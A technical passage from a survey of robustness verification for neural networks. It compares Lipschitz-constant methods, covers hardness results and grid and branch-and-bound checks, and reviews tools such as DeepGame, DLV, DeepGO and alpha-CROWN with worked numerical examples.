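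Exact values make it possible to measure how loose other bounds are. Jordan and Dimakis did this for two kinds of small network. The first distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s and has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. The second has ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units. They computed constants on L∞ balls of radius 0.1 for the first kind and over the whole unit cube for the second.

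| Method | MNIST, radius 0.1: time | Excess over exact constant | Ten inputs, unit cube: time | Excess over exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0 | 39 s | 0 |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | 39% | 0.03 s | 362% |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 s | 63% | 0.001 s | 388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | 114% | 2.7 s | 39% |
| Product of layer norms | under 0.001 s | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |

On the small balls, Fast-Lip is tighter than LipSDP and about 10,000 times faster. On the whole cube, its bound is almost five times the true constant, while LipSDP's is only 39% too high. Part of this reversal may come from the norm, because converting an L2 constant to L∞ can loosen the bound by a factor of 28 with 784 inputs but only 3.2 with ten. The size of the region also matters. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large domains.

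The solver's time also varies a lot. On the MNIST network, the standard deviation was 70 seconds, as large as the mean. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to scale to the largest image classifiers.

LipMIP runs in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can make its answer inexact. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by computing with intervals and always rounding outwards. They prove that their bounds can come as close to the true constant as desired, both for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position. They acknowledge that their method does not scale either.

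### Branch and bound

Another way to reach the exact constant is a branch-and-bound search, which splits the region into parts and keeps a quickly computed upper bound for each. The norm of the gradient at any point where the network is differentiable is a lower bound on the constant for the whole region. The search repeatedly splits the part with the highest upper bound, and stops when that bound is close enough to the best lower bound.

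In the two-input example, Fast-Lip starts with an upper bound of 5. The search then splits the square at u = 0. On the left half, the slope in u is 1 and the slope in v lies between −1 and 0, so the bound is 2. On the right half, the slope in u is 3 and the bound is 4. The gradient at u = 0.1, v = 0.1 is (3, −1), which gives a lower bound of 4. The upper and lower bounds match after one split, so the constant is exactly 4 and there is no need to split the left half.

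*LipBaB* and a 2025 method by Shi and colleagues both use branch and bound. According to Kuang and colleagues, Biertümpfel and colleagues (2026) combine an exponential-time search with a semidefinite program to reduce the overestimation that comes from using the program alone. Robustness verifiers also split regions, but they bound the margin directly.

### What is proved about difficulty

All these exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global L2 constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP.

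That result leaves room for a fast algorithm with a guaranteed approximation, say within a factor of two. Jordan and Dimakis rule this out for the L1 and L∞ constants. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which states that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c above 0, where N is the size of the network's description. The guaranteed error factor of any fast method must therefore grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. (A fast method may still do well on most networks. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every network.)

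The hard cases in these proofs can have many inputs, so the problem might be easier with only a few. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, a tester can list every linear piece and compute its gradient. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 pieces if it has two inputs, and at most about 19 trillion if it has ten.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm can do much better than this enumeration in the worst case, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Under that assumption, the running time for a fixed number of layers must grow like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs. This holds for the L1, L2 and L∞ constants, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, approximating the constant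 is hard in the same sense. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed number of inputs.

Approximation is more promising for networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues give a randomised approximation algorithm for an equivalent geometric problem, and the exponent in its running time no longer depends on the number of inputs. They credit a deterministic version to Cao and colleagues (2026).

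They also identify an easy special case, input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are non-negative so that the output is a convex function of the input. For these networks, computing the global L1 constant takes polynomial time. A convex function is steepest far from the origin, where the biases no longer matter, so it is enough to remove the biases and run the network on each input that has one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. With 784 pixels, that is 1,568 runs. The same method works for L∞, but the inputs are then the corners of a cube, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them.

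This shortcut does not extend to the margin, because the difference between two convex class scores is generally not convex. The tester can still bound the margin's constant by the sum of the two scores' constants.

Computing the safe radius directly is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius in L1 distance within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of units.

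### Why a small enough region is easy

Kuang and colleagues state, without proof, that the local constant can be computed in polynomial time to any accuracy if the radius is small enough. This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern either the whole input space or regions that can contain very many linear pieces. If x is not on a crease, a small enough ball around it lies inside one linear piece, and a single gradient gives the constant for that ball.

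The drawback is that the ball has to be very small. Suppose a first-layer unit has 784 weights of size 0.05, and its input at x is 0.5. Changing x by d in L∞ distance can move the unit's input by up to 784 × 0.05 × d = 39.2d, so the unit can switch at a distance of about 0.013. In a network with thousands of units, some will be much closer to switching.

Between these extremes, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of undecided units. Ten undecided units have at most 1,024 on–off patterns, and a tester can compute the gradient for each. A linear program can check whether any input in the region produces a given pattern. Fifty undecided units have up to about 10¹⁵ patterns, too many to try one by one.

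Kuang and colleagues' claim also needs an exception for inputs that lie on creases. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Every linear piece therefore reaches the origin, so the local constant on any ball around the origin, however small, equals the global one. Some of the hard cases that Froese and colleagues discuss are such networks. Inputs on creases are rare, but the original input in the two-input example is one of them.

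In a grid check, smaller boxes usually leave fewer units undecided, so splitting the region lowers K as well as r. However, the tester then has to compute a constant for every box. At the speeds Jordan and Dimakis measured on their small MNIST network, 10,000 boxes would take Fast-Lip 20 seconds, LipLP 38 minutes and LipMIP eight days, although LipMIP would probably be faster on boxes with few undecided units.

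## Choosing the grid step and counting the points

The tester does not know the smallest margin in advance, so the practical approach is to start with a coarse grid and refine it. How fine the grid can get depends mainly on n, the number of inputs.

### The procedure

For an L∞ region of radius d around x, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose raw scores or probabilities, and obtain a guaranteed margin constant K for that choice, in L∞ distance and valid throughout the region.
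2. Start with N = 1.
3. Divide the region into N equal parts along each axis, and run the network at the centre of each of the Nⁿ boxes.
4. If the margin of class c is zero or negative at any centre, stop. The answer changes there, or two classes tie.
5. Otherwise, let m be the smallest margin. The covering radius is d/N, so if m is greater than K·d/N, stop. The region is safe.
6. If not, set N to the smallest whole number above K·d/m and return to step 3, unless Nⁿ is more runs than the tester can afford.

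For the two-input network, with d = 0.2 and K = 4, the procedure runs like this:

| N | Tests | Smallest margin m | Threshold K·d/N | K·d/m | Next N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.233 | 0.267 | 3.43 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 4.44 | safe |

The total is 55 tests, 30 of them on grids that gave no conclusive result. With many inputs, it is still better to raise N by one each time than to double it. With ten inputs, the grids from N = 1 to N = 5 have 10.9 million boxes in total, 90% of them in the last grid. Doubling would take N from 4 to 8, and the grid with N = 8 has 1.07 billion boxes.

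The true smallest margin in this region is 0.1, so the procedure would have stopped at N = 9 at the latest.

### How the number of points grows

A grid that includes the boundary of the region has 2d/τ + 1 points along each axis and (2d/τ + 1)ⁿ in total. (Testing box centres instead saves one point per axis.) The earlier grid of 121 points for two inputs had 11 per axis. The same number per axis is much more expensive for larger networks:

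| Inputs | 2 per axis | 5 per axis | 11 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 121 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 784 | 10²³⁶ | 10⁵⁴⁸ | 10⁸¹⁶ |

A computer that runs the network a million times per second would need about seven hours to check 2.6 × 10¹⁰ points. For a 784-pixel image, cutting each axis once produces about 10²³⁶ boxes, too many for any computer to check.

The number of points per axis is roughly K·d/m, which is the radius of the region divided by the radius that one test certifies. A small K alone therefore doesn't guarantee a small grid. For example, dividing all the scores by 10 makes both K and m ten times smaller, so the number of points stays the same.

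Wu and colleagues remark that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. In fact the permitted step is inversely proportional to the constant, so the number of points per axis grows in proportion to K and the total grows like Kⁿ. Doubling K multiplies the total by about 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and 10²³⁶ for 784. (They also say that the approximation error is inversely proportional to the constants. That is right for the largest error their theorem permits, because a larger constant forces a finer grid.)

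A tighter constant lowers the base of this power but leaves the exponent at n. Suppose a better method makes K a third smaller, roughly the improvement that ECLipsE achieved over the product of layer norms on the MNIST network of width 100. A grid that needed 11 points per axis then needs 8. The total falls from 121 to 64 for two inputs, and from 26 billion to about 1 billion for ten, which may make the check feasible. For 784 inputs it falls from 10⁸¹⁶ to 10⁷⁰⁸, which makes no practical difference.

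For an image with 784 inputs, either K is below m/d and a single test is enough, or the full grid has at least 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. With a billion runs, a tester can check 2 points per axis for up to 29 inputs, 5 for up to 12, 11 for up to 8, and 101 for up to 4.

### A lower bound for any choice of test points

Cleverer placement of the test points cannot avoid this growth. Suppose the tester knows K and can run the network anywhere, but cannot see its weights. If every test returns the margin m, a proof that the region is safe needs at least Nⁿ tests, where N is now K·d/m rounded down. The full grid needs (N + 1)ⁿ, so it is close to the best possible. This is a classical result in optimisation theory, where the usual task is to find the minimum of a Lipschitz function on a cube. The proof constructs a function that defeats any smaller set of tests:

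1. Divide the region into Nⁿ equal boxes. Each extends d/N from its centre along every axis, and d/N is at least m/K.
2. With fewer than Nⁿ tests, at least one box has no test point in its interior. Let p be the centre of that box.
3. Take a margin that equals m everywhere outside the box and falls at rate K towards p inside it. At p it has fallen by K·d/N, which is at least m, so it is zero or negative there.
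4. This margin has Lipschitz constant K and agrees with every test. So does a margin that equals m everywhere. The tests cannot tell the unsafe network from the safe one.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every test returns m whatever the tester chooses. Choosing tests at random doesn't help either. If the bad box is equally likely to be any of the Nⁿ boxes, q tests find it with probability at most q/Nⁿ. A ReLU network with a few thousand units can compute the bad function for 784 inputs.

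The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs n, whichever norm is used. In any norm, a ball of radius ρ has (ρ/d)ⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius d, so covering a ball of radius d takes at least (d/ρ)ⁿ balls of radius ρ. If each test certifies a ball of radius ρ and the region is a ball with a radius just 10% larger, a network with 784 inputs needs at least 10³² tests.

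### What the weights add

The lower bound applies to a tester who knows only K and the test results. A tester who can read the weights has much more information. If the weights can be used to prove that the margin is linear on a box, the margin's value and gradient at one point give its exact minimum there. In the two-input example, using a separate Lipschitz constant for each of four boxes reduced the number of tests from 25 to 4. Even the bad function in the proof would be easy to detect from the network that computes it, because the position of p appears in the biases.

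For networks with smooth activations such as tanh, the weights also limit how fast the slopes can change. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive such limits and use them to check a condition g ≥ 0 on a box. Let w be the distance from the centre of the box to each face, S the sum of the absolute slopes at the centre, and H a bound on the second derivative in every direction. Then everywhere in the box,

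g ≥ g(centre) − w·S − ½·H·n·w².

The term w·S comes from slopes the tester has computed, so only the last term is uncertain, and it shrinks with the square of w. For n = 4, w = 0.01 and H = 1, the last term is 0.0002, whereas the Lipschitz bound with an L2 constant of 1 would allow a change of 0.02.

Reaching a precision δ therefore requires boxes with sides proportional to √δ instead of δ, and the exponent in the number of boxes falls from n to n/2. For four inputs, a cube with sides of 1, δ = 0.001 and both constants equal to 1, the worst-case limits that Wei and colleagues prove are of the order of 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes with the Lipschitz bound and 1.6 × 10⁷ with the curvature bound. The second number still grows exponentially with n. The curvature method does not work for ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly between linear pieces.

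Weng and colleagues' worst-case hardness result for the maximum safe radius applies even to testers who can see the whole network, including its weights.

### Inputs that are already discrete

An 8-bit greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a perturbation region contains finitely many images. A tester who runs the network on all of them needs no Lipschitz constant. This check is exact, and any positive margin at each image is enough to establish robustness.

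This works when only a few pixels can change. A 784-pixel image has 784 × 255 = 199,920 variants that differ in one pixel, and a tester can run them all in seconds or minutes. The pixel-count search of Ruan and colleagues uses a coarse grid for each pixel, but a grid is unnecessary when only one pixel of a digital image changes. Changing exactly two pixels gives about 20 billion variants, which is still feasible for a small network.

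Exhaustive testing is infeasible if every pixel can change, even by only one level. Each of the 784 pixels can go down one level, stay the same or go up one level, which gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Black pixels can only stay the same or get brighter, so a handwritten digit with 600 black pixels has fewer variants, about 10²⁶⁸.

A Lipschitz constant K can let us check all of these images with a single test at x. With pixels scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one level is 1/255, so the test is enough if K/255 is less than m. For m = 0.5, K has to be below 127.5. If K is larger, the test is inconclusive even for images one level away. Discrete pixel values also help a little on coarser grids. If the test values of a pixel are three levels apart, every permitted value is within one level of a test value, whereas a continuous pixel value could be one and a half levels away.

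The guarantee covers only the images in the list. If software rescales or sharpens an image before the network receives it, the tester should list the stored images and run each one through the same software.

### Grid checks in control engineering

Full grids are practical for networks with few inputs, and control engineering has many of these. The input there is the state of a machine, which for a pendulum consists of an angle and a speed. Engineers prove that a controller is safe or stable by finding a suitable function of the state:

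- A Lyapunov function decreases along every path the system can take until the system is close to its target.
- A barrier function is positive on all unsafe states, and the controller never lets it rise from zero or below to a positive value.
- A ranking supermartingale decreases on average by at least a fixed amount per step, which suits systems with random disturbances.

If the function is a neural network V, verification requires proving that the required condition holds at every state. The covering proof is the same as before, except that the amount by which V satisfies the condition replaces the margin.

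Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, build the constant from its parts. If the state changes by s, the controller's action changes by at most L_π·s, where L_π is the controller's Lipschitz constant. The next state depends on both the state and the action, so it changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·s, where L_f is the constant of the system. V is evaluated at both the next state and the current one, which gives

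K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

At every grid point, the average value of V after one step must be more than K·r below its current value. Sampling the random disturbance would give only a statistical estimate of that average, so Lechner and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into cells and compute a guaranteed upper bound. When a grid point fails, they use it to train V further and repeat the check. The training also penalises a large L_V, because a smaller L_V lowers K and makes the threshold easier to meet.

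Lechner and colleagues verified two systems with two state variables each, using covering radii of 0.002 and 0.01 in L1 distance. The states to check had an L1 norm between 0.2 and 0.5. A square grid would need about 105,000 points for the smaller radius and 4,200 for the larger. With a third state variable and the same limits, the smaller radius would require about 66 million points. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and suggest using different spacings in different parts of the region.

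There are two ways to vary the spacing. One is to use a smaller K where V is flatter. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) reports that local constants for the Lyapunov function greatly speed up exploration of safe states without affecting the guarantees. The other is to use a coarser grid where the margin is larger. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) does this for a system with two state variables.

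Their barrier function h is negative inside the safe set. They require the next value of h to be at most 0.8h − 0.01 at the test points, but only at most 0.6h between them. The slack between these limits is 0.01 + 0.2|h|, which grows deeper inside the set. With their constants, K is about 3.4, and the permitted distance to the nearest test point rises from about 0.003 at the edge to about 0.04 in the innermost of 32 bands. A uniform grid needed 2,788,210 points. A grid with a different density in each band needed 273,676, and the check took 15 seconds on a laptop.

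However, this check is not a proof, because Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated the constant of the controlled system from sampled pairs of states, which can make K too low.

Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, apply a grid check to the power supply of electric railways, with one state variable for each substation. Training and checking together took 22 seconds for three substations, 295 seconds for four and 2,361 seconds for five. A method that used a logic solver instead of a grid took 3,664 seconds for four substations and failed after more than 13 hours for five.

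The method gains speed by giving up the guarantee. Liu and colleagues estimate the constant of the system from its slopes at a single state, and the constant of V from its slopes at the grid points. Even with exact constants, their formula for K is wrong for the condition they check. The condition concerns the slope of V multiplied by the system's velocity f, but their formula, L_V·(1 + L_f), leaves out how fast the slope of V can change. Suppose there is one state variable, f is close to 1, and the slope of V goes from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.001. The product then changes by about 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is about 2,000, whereas the formula gives 2 when L_V = L_f = 1.

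Wei and colleagues avoid this error by including the curvature of V in their constant. They also build V so that its Lipschitz constant has a known limit, which means they don't have to estimate it. Instead of visiting a full grid, they split only the boxes that remain undecided. Their times for checking that V decreases, on one graphics processor, show how the cost changes when the limit on the Lipschitz constant of V doubles:

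| System | Inputs | Time, lower limit | Time, doubled limit | Growth | Growth of a full grid if K doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.72 s | 0.73 s | 1.0 | 4 |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 11 s | 15 s | 1.3 | 16 |
| Flying drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 293 s | 506 s | 1.7 | 64 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 5.1 h | 9.5 h | 1.9 | 256 |

The growth is far slower than for a full grid, probably in part because the method uses curvature and splits only where necessary. But Wei and colleagues retrained V for each limit, and a steeper V can have larger margins, which would leave K·d/m almost unchanged. Their algorithm can also report success when it has shown only that the condition holds to within the tolerance δ. A strict proof requires the lower bound itself to be zero or higher on every box.

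The number of inputs affects the checking time much more than the constant does. Between the drone and the robot arm, two extra inputs multiplied the time by 68, although the systems also differ in other ways. At that rate, a system with ten inputs would take almost four weeks, and one with twelve would take about five years.

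## Searching a grid too large to visit in full

Several groups have applied grid methods to image networks, although a grid over 784 pixels has far too many points to test. They use a search algorithm to choose a small part of the grid to visit. Finding one adversarial example is enough to show that a region is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires a valid reason for skipping every point the search does not visit.

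### Layer-by-layer search

Huang and colleagues change the values inside the network as well as the pixels. Their tool, DLV, works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a layer and select the units whose values at x lie furthest from the layer's average.
2. Let each selected unit move up or down in fixed steps, within set limits.
3. Check the network's answer at the resulting combinations of values. If it changes, look for an image that produces those values, because some combinations correspond to no image.
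4. If the answer does not change, go to the next layer and repeat the search with finer steps. A sequence of these finer steps should reproduce each step of the previous layer.

A network that separates the points above a curve from those below it illustrates the purpose of step 4. It has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. DLV first tested nine points spaced 1 apart around the input (3.59, 1.11). The network put all nine in the same class, although the curve crosses the region. DLV then varied two units of the first hidden layer and found a point of the other class. With a Lipschitz constant K, the deeper search would not have been needed as a safeguard, because the nine margins would have failed the test against K·r.

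On an MNIST network with 21,632 units in its first hidden layer, DLV let selected units change by −1, 0 or 1. With up to 150 units selected, it found a different class for most images within 100 changes. With up to 40 units, it reported that the image was safe in every layer.

Forty units with three values each have about 10¹⁹ combinations, too many for DLV to list, so it divides the units into groups and treats the groups as independent. This is a strong assumption. If the margin is 0.5 and each of two groups can lower it by 0.3, each group passes when checked alone, but together they bring the margin to −0.1. The verdict "safe" also depends on the steps being minimal, and Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal steps is not practical.

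*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* reports that the method scales to VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. For one street sign, DLV found no adversarial example in a search over 20,000 of the second layer's 3.2 million units. The search covered only 0.6% of those units, so the result applies to a small part of the possible changes.

DLV was more convincing as a way to find adversarial examples. It found one for 98% of 500 MNIST images when it could change up to 450 units. A gradient-based attack called JSMA succeeded on 99%, with changes less than half as large in L2 distance.

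### The game in DeepGame

Wu and colleagues search for the finite maximum safe radius, the distance from x to the nearest misclassified grid point. Their tool, DeepGame, treats the search as a game. Player I picks a group of pixels, and Player II raises or lowers one pixel in that group by τ. They take turns until the network misclassifies the image or the image leaves the perturbation region. Both players choose moves to keep the final image as close to x as possible. Their moves can reach every grid point, so optimal play ends at the nearest misclassified one.

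Grouping pixels helps the search find promising ones early. DeepGame can group them by how strongly they affect the network's output, or with SIFT, an algorithm that picks out distinctive parts of a picture without using the network.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the game tree has roughly 1000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ nodes for MNIST, CIFAR and traffic-sign images, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for the larger ImageNet photographs. Many nodes are duplicates, because 20 different steps can be taken in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders that all lead to the same image. Removing the duplicates still leaves far too many grid points to visit, so DeepGame stops early and reports an upper and a lower bound.

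The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up part of the tree by repeating four steps:

1. Start at x and move down the tree to a node with no children yet. At each branch, choose a child at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. The weight is high if earlier games through that child ended close to x, or if the search has rarely tried it.
2. Add the node's children to the tree.
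3. From each new child, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Pass the final distance back up the tree and keep the closest adversarial example.

This upper bound is valid however coarse the grid is.

The lower bound comes from A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the node with the lowest estimated total distance. For a grid point s with margin m, DeepGame uses the estimate

‖s − x‖ + m/K,

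where K is the sum of two class constants. The second term is the radius that a test at s certifies, so no adversarial example can be closer to s than that. If the estimate never exceeds the true total distance, the first adversarial example that A* selects is the nearest one on the grid.

In L1 the estimate has this property if every step leads away from x, because the distances along the path then add up. In L2, which Wu and colleagues use in their main experiment, the estimate can be too high. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the nearest misclassified grid point is (τ, τ), at distance 1.41τ. At (τ, 0), the certified radius can be close to τ, so the estimate can be close to 2τ. A* may then return a more distant adversarial example first. Replacing the sum with √(‖s − x‖² + (m/K)²) would correct this for steps that lead away from x.

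DeepGame also raises its lower bound whenever it has explored a whole level of the tree. Wu and colleagues justify this by stating that all nodes on a level are equally far from x, which is not true in L2. Two steps lead to a distance of 2τ if they change the same pixel, but 1.41τ if they change different ones. Exploring t levels therefore rules out misclassified grid points only at distances below √(t + 1)·τ.

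### DeepGame's results

For one MNIST image of a 4, DeepGame computed an L2 upper bound of 2.84, almost 240 times its lower bound of 0.012. Each iteration of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes, while A* iterations went from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

Wu and colleagues do not state the Lipschitz constant or τ for this experiment, and they do not report checking the step condition, so the lower bound of 0.012 is not an established guarantee. Even if the condition held, a lower bound on the grid distance would have to be reduced to account for inputs between grid points. With 784 pixels the theorem's L2 error is 14τ, so the reduced bound, 0.012 − 14τ, is positive only if τ is below 0.00086, less than a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. A single test at x could certify the same radius of 0.012 if the probability margin is close to 1 and K is at most about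 83.

To see how the number of pixels affects the bounds, Wu and colleagues divided the same image into ten groups of pixels and let the search change two groups at first, then more, up to all ten. Each time they ran 10 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they added groups.

This is unsurprising given the size of the tree. With 784 pixels, x has up to 1,568 neighbours on the grid, up to 1.2 million grid points two steps away and up to 640 million three steps away. A thousand iterations may not be enough to expand all the neighbours of x. The true safe radius cannot grow as more pixels become changeable, so any rise in the upper bound is due to an incomplete search.

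In another version of the game, Player I tries to keep the final image far from x while Player II still tries to bring it close. The outcome measures the robustness of the most robust group of pixels. For a CIFAR picture of a ship, with the pixels split into ten groups, the L2 upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then 1.75 over three iterations. Changing pixels in any one group is therefore enough to produce an adversarial example within 1.75 of the original. The lower bound was 0.48, with the same reservations as before.

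DeepGame did well as an attack. Given ten minutes per image, it found adversarial examples on MNIST that changed 6.1 pixels on average and took 4 seconds each. A standard optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 7.1 pixels and 17 seconds. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues deliberately let A* overestimate distances, which speeds up the search but gives up the lower bound. They also tested a network that had won a contest for recognising traffic lights. It has 37,632 inputs, and changing an average of 4.85 of them changed its classification. In one picture, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

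### DeepGO and the lower envelope

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the Lipschitz constant to decide where to test next. Their tool, DeepGO, finds the range of a function of the network's outputs. If that function is the margin, its minimum shows whether the region is safe.

With one input, each tested point puts a lower limit on the margin, which falls away from the point on both sides at rate K. The highest of these limits at each input form a sawtooth curve, the lower envelope, and the margin never lies below it. Between neighbouring test points a and b, the envelope is lowest at

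(a + b)/2 − (g(b) − g(a))/(2K),

where its height is

(g(a) + g(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2.

DeepGO runs the network at the lowest point of the whole envelope, updates the envelope and repeats. The smallest tested margin is an upper bound on the minimum, and the lowest point of the envelope is a lower bound. The search stops when these bounds differ by at most a chosen error ε.

Take the top edge of the square in the two-input example, where v = 0.2 and u runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The margin there is 0.3 + u for negative u and 0.3 + 3u for positive u. DeepGO starts by testing both ends, and we again use K = 4:

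| Step | Tested u | Margin | Lowest point of the envelope | Smallest tested margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.3, at u = −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.05, at u = −0.1625 and u = −0.0375 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1625 | 0.1375 | −0.05, at u = −0.0375 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0.2625 | 0.044 | 0.1 |

In step 1, the test at u = −0.1 replaces the tooth of height −0.3 with two new ones, each halfway between the old tooth's height and the tested margin, at (0.2 − 0.3)/2 = −0.05. Step 2 raises one of them to 0.044, but the other stays at −0.05 until step 3, so the lower bound does not rise in step 2. Ruan and colleagues overlook such ties when they state that the lower bound rises at every step, but the bounds still converge. After step 3 the envelope is positive everywhere, so five tests prove the edge safe. A uniform grid of interval centres with the same K needs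 seven tests.

For several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. The outer search varies the first input, and for each value it tries, an inner search finds the minimum over the remaining inputs. This minimum changes no faster than K with the outer input, so the same envelope applies as long as the outer search uses the inner search's lower bound. But the number of tests multiplies at each level, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for a full grid.

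Ruan and colleagues emphasise that the algorithm's performance does not depend on the size of the network. This is true of the number of tests for a given K and number of inputs, but a larger network takes longer to run and often has a larger guaranteed constant.

To speed up the search, DeepGO can replace K with the steepest slope between neighbouring test points, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. In the example, the two ends give a slope of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so a factor of 1.1 gives K = 2.2, although the true slope reaches 3. Updating K this way may still lead to the right minimum in the long run, but the bound when the search stops is no longer proven.

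*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later tool that also computes reachable outputs but is not limited to one type of network.

### A few pixels, or the motion in a video

Another way to shrink the grid is to limit how many pixels may change. The pixel-count search of Ruan, Wu and colleagues, from 2018 and 2019, does this by trying every choice of t pixels. The number of choices limits how far it can go. With 784 pixels and four test values for each changed pixel, a complete search requires:

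| Pixels changed | Choices of pixels | Runs of the network | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 0.003 seconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 4.9 million | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 80 million | 5.1 billion | 85 minutes |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 4.0 trillion | 46 days |

These counts leave out any refinement that a proof with K·r might require. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the attack based on this search took only 0.17 seconds per MNIST image and changed 10.9 pixels on average. For a typical image, a complete search can cover changes to perhaps three pixels, while the attack's adversarial examples change about eleven, so the cases in between remain undecided.

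Wu and Kwiatkowska extended the game to video classifiers in 2019. Player I picks the optical flow between two frames, and Player II changes numbers within it. A gradient-based search provides upper bounds and A* provides lower bounds. Optical flow describes motion naturally, but the grid is still large because the flow has two numbers per pixel, or about 1.5 million for a clip of 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The lower bounds also need the missing link between changes in the flow and changes in the video.

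### Why splitting beats a uniform grid

A uniform grid must be as fine everywhere as the point with the smallest margin requires. An adaptive search tests the centre of a box, accepts the box if the margin there exceeds K·r, and otherwise splits it. It therefore makes small boxes only where the margin is small.

Suppose the region is a cube with sides of 1. The margin is 0.1 at one corner and increases by the L∞ distance from that corner. The tester has the valid but loose constant K = 4. A uniform grid needs 16 boxes along each axis. An adaptive search that halves every side of each undecided box proceeds as follows:

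- The whole cube fails, and so do all the boxes with sides of 1/2.
- Of the boxes with sides of 1/4, only those within 1/2 of the bad corner fail.
- Of the boxes with sides of 1/8 that come from these, only the one at the corner fails.
- Its parts, with sides of 1/16, all pass.

| Inputs | Uniform grid | Adaptive search, including failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 41 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 545 |
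| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.1 million |
| 784 | 10⁹⁴⁴ | 10⁴⁷² |

Splitting makes an infeasible check easy for ten inputs, but the check with 784 inputs remains infeasible. Splitting also has no advantage when the margin is equally low everywhere, which is the case used to derive the lower bound on the number of tests.

### Bounding each piece from the weights

Current verifiers replace the test at the centre of a box. That test uses a Lipschitz constant, which allows the margin to fall at rate K in every direction. These verifiers instead use the network's weights to compute a linear function that lies below the margin throughout the box, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

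The two-input example shows the difference. Its margin is 0.5 + 3·ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(v), with u and v between −0.2 and 0.2. On this square:

- ReLU(u) is at least αu, for any α between 0 and 1.
- ReLU(−u) is at most 0.1 − 0.5u.
- ReLU(v) is at most 0.1 + 0.5v.

Substituting these lines gives

margin ≥ 0.3 + (3α + 0.5)·u − 0.5v.

With α = ½, which makes the lower line for ReLU(u) parallel to its upper line, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.2, so the check is inconclusive. With α = 0, the lowest value is 0.1, the true minimum, so one calculation proves what took 25 tests with the global constant. The α-CROWN method searches for good values of α automatically, and every value it tries gives a valid bound.

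If the best bound is still negative, the verifier splits the problem. It can divide the box, but for image networks it usually picks a ReLU whose state is undecided and handles the on and off cases separately. The number of parts then depends on the number of undecided ReLUs instead of the number of pixels. The verifier discards a whole branch as soon as the branch's lower bound is positive, so it does not need to examine every part.

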